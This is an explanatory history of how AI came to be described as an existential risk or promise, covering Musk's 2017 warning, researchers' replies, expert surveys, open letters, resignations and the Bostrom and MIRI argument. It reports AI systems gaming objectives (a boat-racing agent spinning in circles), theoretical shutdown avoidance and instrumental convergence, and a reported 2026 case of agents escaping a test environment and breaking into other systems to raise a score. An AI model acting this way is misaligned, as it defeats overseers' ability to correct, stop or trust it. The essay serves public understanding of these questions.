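# How AI came to be described as an existential promise or peril, 2017 to 2025

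## Claims about AI's stakes in 2017 and how they were received

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating text or planning a route. Most public argument about it has concerned ordinary matters like jobs, privacy and accidents, but for decades a smaller group has argued over whether AI could end human civilisation or permanently improve it. In 2017 most scientists, officials and reporters treated such claims as extravagant. By 2025 heads of AI companies, prize-winning scientists and governments were making them, and in polls about half of Americans agreed with some of them.

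### Terms

An *existential risk*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, is the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *Extinction risk* is narrower and covers only the danger that every human dies. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out some day whatever it does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. *Existential promise* is the hopeful counterpart, the claim that AI could permanently transform human life for the better, for example by ending most disease or scarcity, rather than just bring smaller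 improvements such as safer cars or better search results.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. No system in 2017 came close, and the famous ones were narrow. AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go but could do nothing else. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because a machine as good as a human engineer could work on its own design.

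*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The machine need not be malicious or conscious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the usual account in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, which is incomplete because they cannot write down everything they care about. A sufficiently capable machine then pursues that objective at the expense of whatever they left out. It also tries to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve its objective while off.

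The remaining terms concern the public. *Framing* is presenting a subject so that some features stand out and others recede. For example, one reporter can present a laboratory result as a medical advance, and another can present it as a step towards machines nobody can stop. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it affects what people say and do. The *Overton window* is the range of positions people can voice in public at a given time without losing standing.

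What people believe, how much they think about it and what they can say without ridicule can all change independently. A voter may tell a pollster that AI could wipe out humanity and then not think about it again for a year. A researcher may privately put the chance at one in ten but not tell colleagues. If the Overton window widens and that researcher starts talking, it looks to outsiders like a change of mind. A burst of public warnings is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that anyone has changed their beliefs.

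### The warning before 2017

The claim was not new in 2017. Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014, had already brought the subject to a wide readership. The book's central premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. If the thesis holds, a machine will not necessarily become benevolent as it becomes more intelligent, so its makers have to get the goal right beforehand.

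Critics often took Bostrom to be predicting that such machines were imminent. He explicitly declined to, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell stressed in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2016 reply to one of those critics. Dafoe and Russell thought the book's strength was its explanation of why the consequences could be arbitrarily bad and why the work should begin well in advance. The debate's best-known warning and its largest promise both came from Bostrom, who, as they noted, expected success to bring "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment".

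Famous people took up the warning quickly. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That December a reporter asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about the software he used to speak, and he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster while biological evolution held humans back, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expressed similar concern in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). He expected machines to do many jobs first, mostly to people's benefit, and to become a concern a few decades later.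 In the fuller text in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, he added that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

Many people in the field resented the attention. Yoshua Bengio, who led a machine-learning laboratory in Montreal and would sign a statement on extinction risk in 2023, told a reporter in 2015 that his colleagues were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, he said that such talk confused the public, that it might put off investors and students, and that some unstable person might believe it and attack a researcher.

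### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg

On 15 July 2017 Musk appeared before the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him with a grin whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk answered seriously that robots would do everything better than people, but said he was more worried that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", which people did not fully appreciate. According to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), he generally found regulation "irksome" but wanted AI regulated before anything went wrong, because by the time governments reacted it would be too late. When some governors questioned whether to regulate an unfinished technology, he proposed that government start by gaining "insight" into the state of research.

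Musk supported his claim by citing his own access to AI and by telling a story about how things might go wrong. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, describes him as "unusually subdued" as he told the governors that he had access to the most cutting-edge AI and that people should be really concerned. His story was similar to one he had told in a Werner Herzog documentary. In the documentary version, a hedge fund tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war. This is a loss-of-control story of the kind Russell describes, in which a machine follows an objective that omits something important.

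His wording was looser than the definitions above. He spoke of civilisation, which can fall and leave survivors who rebuild it. Bostrom would not count that as an existential catastrophe. He also talked about robots going down the street killing people, and people remembered that image.

Eight days later, a viewer of a live broadcast by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, asked him about Musk's remarks. Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, reports that Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic", did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and thought it "pretty irresponsible" of them. He listed ways in which AI was already improving lives, but granted that any technology can be used for good or bad and that builders need to be careful about what they build. Two days later, Musk replied on Twitter that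 he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". That evening, Zuckerberg posted about the promise of AI in healthcare and driving and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award, according to Vanian (2017) in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*.

Musk and Zuckerberg had already argued about this in private. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's house on 19 November 2014, where Zuckerberg and several of his researchers and executives tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears. A few weeks later Musk telephoned one of the guests, Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, to ask for the names of top researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Each man had a business that depended on AI, and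 Musk's critics already suspected that his warnings served to improve his image.

Zuckerberg used the word "irresponsible" to criticize saying something in public, and a person can deserve that criticism whether or not the statement is true. Much of what researchers said that month was criticism of the same kind.

### What the researchers objected to and what they granted

*Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) contains five statements. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called Musk's "obsession" a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, called Musk's remarks alarmist and cited his own survey of 300 leading researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. Martin Ford, a writer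 on automation, thought the relevant developments were at least 30 to 50 years away. He opposed immediate regulation, partly because the United States was competing with China.

All three thought that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from *present harms*, the damage AI already does, or from harms expected soon. Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, made a similar complaint, but he thought the greater immediate risk was a society that put exponential economic growth ahead of the environment and human welfare.

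Other researchers challenged Musk's authority. At a robotics event two days after the speech, Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of the field, said that the people giving such warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves" and so did not know how hard it is to get anything working as a product. In the same report, Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics made one of the few flat denials of the episode: "We will always be in charge of our technology." Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* quotes David Ha, a researcher at Google, who wrote that he too had access to the most cutting-edge AI and "frankly I'm not impressed at all by it". Ha's remark is a fair answer to Musk, who had based his case on what he had seen, but it has less bearing on Bostrom's case, which never depended on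 the AI systems of the time.

Musk's critics were scornful, but they also conceded some of his points. Ford called his concerns "legitimate" and said nobody should dismiss them. Walsh agreed that governments should start regulating AI at once, though he meant the "stupid AI" of 2017, with its biased algorithms and its use in weapons. He was calm about superintelligence largely because he expected researchers to have finished developing safeguards by the time it arrived, which implies that somebody should be working on them. Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), called takeover scenarios "rather far-fetched" and said the White House's 2016 report on AI had left them out. But in Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, he also said he could not argue against a small set of people thinking about such scenarios, and objected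 instead to "Mr. Musk's megaphone".

These were perhaps a dozen people whom reporters had called or whose posts reporters had noticed. Inverse presented them as "the scientific community", but the sample was too small and haphazard to support that description. Their comments do show that a prominent researcher could safely mock the claim in 2017.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who taught at Stanford and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu until 2017. For several years he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a line often quoted without his reasons. In an early version, from Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that overcrowding on Mars might also be a pressing issue by then, but said "I don't know how to productively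 work on that." In March 2016, according to Fortune (2016), he said he didn't object to other people starting committees to study the question but did not want to sit on one. By March 2017 he had also told a Stanford audience that there was "no clear path" to sentient AI, and that the hype about evil machines was whitewashing a more serious problem, the loss of jobs, which Silicon Valley ought to own up to. Lynch (2017) reports that in the same talk Ng said AI, like electricity, would transform every industry. That was about as much as a respectable optimist claimed for AI in 2017, and it falls well short of existential promise.

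Russell answered that distance in time alone is no reason to wait. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. He thought Ng's Mars analogy would be closer if it described a plan to move the human race there with no thought for what people would breathe on arrival. The asteroid analogy addresses only half of Ng's argument, because asteroids are well understood and engineers could start work immediately. Ng had also objected that he had no way to work on a hypothetical mind centuries away.

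AI laboratories gave the better reply to these warnings. OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found in 2015, trained a system to score points in a boat-racing video game, and it did so by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. This was a small example of the fault Russell worries about, an objective that omits what its designers wanted, and researchers could already study it. Metz reports that both OpenAI and DeepMind had AI safety research groups by mid-2018.

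LeCun made a different argument, that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation or domination unless somebody builds one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued that the dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Russell replied that the instinct is unnecessary because staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal. Here the two sides disagreed about the machines themselves, but the quality of the debate soon fell again. In February 2018 Pinker remarked that if Musk were serious he would stop building self-driving cars, and Musk retorted that humanity was in deep trouble if even Pinker could not tell narrow AI from general AI (Morris, 2018).

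In March 2016 the AAAI, on Etzioni's behalf, asked 193 of its fellows, senior figures in the field, when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected that he had not asked about threats. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked highly cited researchers about outcomes, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would prove bad or extremely bad for humanity.

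Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument. Three quarters of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, and when they expected it reveals little about whether they thought it would be dangerous. Both polls were small, but they suggest that a fair number of researchers already took the possibility seriously while their colleagues were ridiculing it in the press. Etzioni's article, for example, had quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologised.

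By the spring of 2018 insiders disagreed about how acceptable it was to worry about the risks of AI, though each may have been right about the people he knew. At a conference that March, Etzioni said that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument", and that its supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Russell, a professor of computer science, was an obvious exception. Dafoe, who by then helped direct a research programme on AI governance at Oxford, told Metz that it was now possible to discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction".

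### Dates, 2017 to 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | Musk tells US governors that AI is a fundamental risk to human civilisation |
| October 2019 | Russell publishes *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping control of advanced AI |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens access to GPT-3, a system that writes fluent text |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a think tank on existential risks, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
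| Early May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announces that he has left Google and warns of AI's dangers |
| Late May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| November 2023 | The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| October 2024 | Hinton shares the Nobel Prize in Physics |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, publishes "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on AI's benefits |
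| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| September 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| October 2025 | Scientists and public figures call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence |

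## Open letters and public resignations

Oren Etzioni and Toby Walsh both criticised Musk in July 2017, but two and a half years earlier all three had signed the same open letter on the future of AI. They could all sign because it committed them to very little. Later letters contained bigger demands and harsher warnings, and from 2024 a few employees of AI companies also resigned publicly.

A signature shows that a named person was willing to publicly endorse a particular statement on a given date. That is direct evidence about which views were acceptable to express in public, but weak evidence about what AI researchers as a whole believe. Organisers choose whom to approach, nobody publishes a list of those who refused, and members of the public could sign several of these letters. The totals below are also hard to compare because the signatories of each letter agreed to something different.

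| Date | Request | Strongest words about danger | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" | "potential pitfalls" | 11,251 |
| January 2017 | Support for 23 principles (the Asilomar principles) | "catastrophic or existential risks" | 5,720 |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | "loss of control of our civilization" | More than 30,000 |
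| May 2023 | Treating the risk as a global priority | "the risk of extinction from AI" | More than 350 at release |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | "potential human extinction" (in the preamble) | More than 700 at release, later more than 130,000 |
| July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development | AI advancing "beyond our ability to understand or control" it | 1,324 by 2 August, all from AI companies |

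### Pitfalls and principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is four paragraphs long and mostly hopeful. It describes the end of disease and poverty as "not unfathomable" and calls for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists Russell, Bostrom, Hawking and all three founders of DeepMind among the first 70 or so signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed.

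The organisers kept the letter mild because Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, wanted common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning the field. They put the stronger language in an attached research agenda, which ended with a warning from Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, that people could one day lose control of superintelligent systems.

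In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up the *Asilomar AI Principles*. Most of the 23 principles concern matters such as research funding, privacy and shared prosperity. The word "existential" appears only in the twenty-first, under which risks from AI require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". A sceptic who puts that impact near zero could sign this while agreeing to do almost nothing. The last principle is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and the list includes no principle that people should refrain from developing it.

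About a third of the signatories were AI or robotics researchers. So well over a thousand people in the field signed a document containing the phrase "existential risks" in the same year that reporters found experts to ridicule Musk. This suggests that the ridicule was partly a reaction to Musk himself and how loudly he spoke. However, the principles were not binding, and in 2023 the institute itself wrote that the planning they called for was "not happening".

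### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It was the first of these letters to ask anybody to stop doing something. It called for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. The letter presents the danger as a series of questions, first about propaganda, then about jobs, and only then about whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

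The letter drew immediate objections, which the organisers answered on 31 March in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Some critics thought the letter fed the hype about AI. The organisers conceded that they might be wrong about how soon AGI would come, but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if they were right. Others complained that the organisers were neglecting present harms. They replied that concern about present harms was compatible with concern about future ones, and that they had supported rules on present harms, including the European Union's AI Act. Others asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The organisers proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, which inspectors could measure.

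Advocates of the six-month pause were less convincing on the worry that other countries would catch up. They wrote that six months was too short for that, but also admitted that the safety rules they wanted would take "longer than 6 months" to arrange. If the pause had to last until the rules were ready, other countries might have time to catch up after all.

Someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters added false names. The organisers then tightened their checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, but acknowledged that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". The prominent names are therefore better evidence of support than the total number of signatures, though even they show only rough agreement with the letter.

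### Why "extinction"

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its Statement on AI Risk, a single 22-word sentence that lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk the world should work to reduce. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested the format. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, a digest of a New York Times report, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. The statement was also a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

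The statement used "extinction" instead of "existential risk", the usual term in the field, to make clear that it meant people dying out. Hendrycks told Heaven, in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, that "existential risk" would have been a "Rorschach-test type of statement", since the phrase "can mean a lot of things to a lot of different people". Bostrom's definition covers more than extinction, and people commonly use the phrase for anything that threatens a company or an economy. Hendrycks added that many of the signatories were worried about other risks too, so "extinction" covers only part of what they feared.

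DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, in which the authors wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that they hoped to "open up discussion". They were trying to make these concerns more acceptable to raise in public. The statement's success is good evidence that the concerns did become more acceptable, but not that the signatories had changed their minds.

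The extinction statement had fewer signatories than the pause letter, but its list was more reliable because staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies among the signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Other signatories included Bengio, Hinton, who had left Google that month, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology.

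The statement warned that AI might kill everyone, which was about the starkest description of the danger in any of the letters, but its request was the vaguest. It proposed no policy, which is one reason people who were racing to build the technology could sign it. A signatory could want a moratorium, oppose one or want more money for safety research.

LeCun, who had signed an open letter on AI in 2015, called the new alarm "preposterously ridiculous". Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, thought it "an absurd use of our time". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society objected that such talk overlooks the harm AI is already doing. Other critics argued that the warning served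 the companies whose leaders had signed it.

Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 either. This is a reasonable answer to Burrell, but not to Whittaker, whose objection was about evidence and can't be met by a list of distinguished names. Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* similarly criticises the questions in the pause letter for setting out no "specific pathway to extinction" and leaving readers with a generic sense of alarm. Russell and others had described a mechanism for loss of control, but the organisers put it in neither text, which probably made the May statement easier to sign.

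### Prohibition, and a milder letter from inside the companies

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This was a much larger demand than a six-month pause, but the language about danger had softened. The preamble lists several concerns, starting with people becoming economically obsolete and losing their freedoms and ending with extinction.

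The list of concerns suited the signatories, a more varied group than before. Hardin's press release for the institute, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton and Bengio alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), an AFP report, gives more than 700 names at release. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 within days, and 5,000 of the later total came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Those larger numbers measure how well the institute reached the public and are very little evidence of what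 experts thought.

The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell, perhaps anticipating the objection that a ban was extreme, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. The text supports both readings because it includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, but nobody has specified who would decide whether they were met. The organisers responded to the worry that people would lose AI's benefits by saying that developers could keep building controllable tools for particular problems in areas such as health and energy.

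The next large letter came from employees of AI companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, the employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not use the word "extinction", and the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

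An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 on 2 August. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and, unlike in 2023, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so it's unclear how far the text was a staff protest and how far it was company policy. Some signatories added much stronger comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

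The employees described competition as the main obstacle to slowing down, since any company or country that did so alone would fall behind. The Future of Life Institute had guessed in 2023 that the laboratories would like a pause but felt unable to take one. The employees presumably asked for an international effort because the usual objection to a slowdown is that it would hand the lead to China.

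Individuals' choices across several of these letters are more informative than the signature totals. Hinton and Bengio signed letters in 2015, May 2023 and 2025, as the wording and demands grew stronger. LeCun signed the 2015 letter but scorned the warnings of 2023. Amodei signed the extinction warning and later the request for tools to slow AI, but not the call for prohibition. Some prominent researchers thus came to support much stronger warnings and demands, while others rejected them, and the heads of the companies accepted the description of the danger well before they accepted any limit on their own work.

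### Three resignations

Resigning from a well-paid job is better evidence of a person's sincerity than signing an open letter, which requires little sacrifice. It is still evidence about only one person.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and soon afterwards current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for whistle-blower protections. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. If so, the silence of other employees in those years does not show that they were content. Leike moved to Anthropic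 and was working there when he signed the July 2026 letter.

Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the company on 9 February 2026. Headlines focused on the line "the world is in peril" from his letter. He attributed that peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only to AI or bioweapons, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He also wrote that both he and the organisation found it hard to let values govern their actions. Business Today (2026) called the letter "cryptic" and noted its many references to poets.

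Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the early stages of training AI models, was much blunter. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt locked in a race, while OpenAI's had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". His remark about OpenAI's staff fits poorly with his claim that AI's builders earnestly believe it could kill everyone.

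Coxon's charge was also narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared that it would. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

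Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, overstates the likeness when he calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's and concludes that what had changed was the reach and the political climate. The line he quotes from Leike is about one company's priorities, Sharma's letter was about the state of the world, and Coxon wrote that the whole industry might kill everyone within a few years.

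The difference in reach is real, but Lichtenberg's numbers should be treated with caution because Fortune's journalists used generative AI to research the article. He reports that Sharma's letter received roughly 1 million views in 48 hours, whereas The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million. The lower figure may be an early count. His figure of 6.1 million for Leike is uncorroborated.

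The reported view counts for Coxon are more consistent than those for Sharma. Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, gives more than 100 million views overnight. Axios reported 115 million the day after the post, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million on 10 September. These figures probably all come from the same view counter on X, so they are not independent. The counter can also count one person several times, so 150 million views does not mean that 150 million people read the post. Coxon drew about 20 times as many views as Sharma by the higher count for Sharma, and about 150 times as many by the lower one.

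Unlike the other two, Coxon had senior colleagues who agreed with him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks was well placed to know his colleagues' views, but Anthropic has always presented itself as the company most worried about safety, and its staff may not share the views of researchers at Meta or in universities. The replies also provoked anger. The computer scientist Cal Newport found them more shocking than the resignation and titled his response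 *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Politicians reacted within a day. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for senators. Lichtenberg reports that a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg found no comparable response to the earlier departures, although Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had responded to the May 2023 statement by saying that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

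Some of these politicians were already convinced of the risks. Lieu had signed the 2023 statement, and Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, had a more telling reaction. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. But Coxon alone can't account for his change of tone, because OpenAI's disclosure in July had already alarmed politicians in Washington.

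## Scientists who changed their minds and the arguments that moved them

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. By the summer of 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could end humanity, while LeCun thought the idea ridiculous. Bengio had read a version of the argument for this danger in 2019 without changing his plans. The argument has several premises, which people can accept or reject separately. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023 mostly because of evidence about how capable machines would become and how soon.

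### The argument around 2017

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, defended a similar one. It comes down to four claims:

1. People can build AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. Making a machine more capable does not give it good goals.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gain power and to stop people from switching it off.
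4. People may discover the problem too late to correct it.

MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) begins its case that such machines are possible with the observation that humans can solve problems in very different domains. Humans did not evolve to build submarines or particle accelerators, so the abilities that let them build these things must be fairly general. Machines with such abilities would be easier to redesign than brains, and much easier to copy.

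The web developer Maciej Cegłowski objected in a talk that the AI systems of the day were simple mathematical objects trained on a lot of data, which did not seem likely to lead to machines that improve themselves. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017) grants that this may be true. Like Russell in his asteroid analogy, MIRI wanted research to start early anyway, "not because we're confident about timelines". But a researcher could accept all of this and still decide to leave the problem to others for the next fifty years.

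The claim about goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence narrowly in *The Superintelligent Will*, as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be highly skilled at all three and use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom adds that an AI with a simple goal like that would be easier to build than one with human-like values. But his thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it doesn't address which ones engineers are likely to produce.

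Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, tried to fill that gap in a talk at Google. His example, in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, is Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom gets 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it takes whichever action gives the highest expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose that probability is already 99.9%. The broom keeps fetching water, because more buckets might raise the probability to 99.99%, adding 0.0009 points, and its score doesn't count flooding. In Soares's version of what Mickey cares about, a flooded workshop subtracts 10 points, so even a 1% chance of a flood lowers Mickey's expected score by 0.1 points, more than a hundred times what the extra certainty adds.

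The same arithmetic gives the broom a reason to stay switched on, and Russell made this point against LeCun. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate goals, such as surviving and keeping one's present aims, are useful for almost any final goal.

Soares considered the obvious fixes. If the broom gets a point for being suspended whenever someone presses the off button, it has a reason to cause or prevent a press, whichever is easier. If Mickey adjusts the scores so that the broom expects the same total either way, that reason disappears, but the broom also has no reason to keep the button working and would approve an update that deleted it. Soares said his field had not found a scheme that avoided all these faults.

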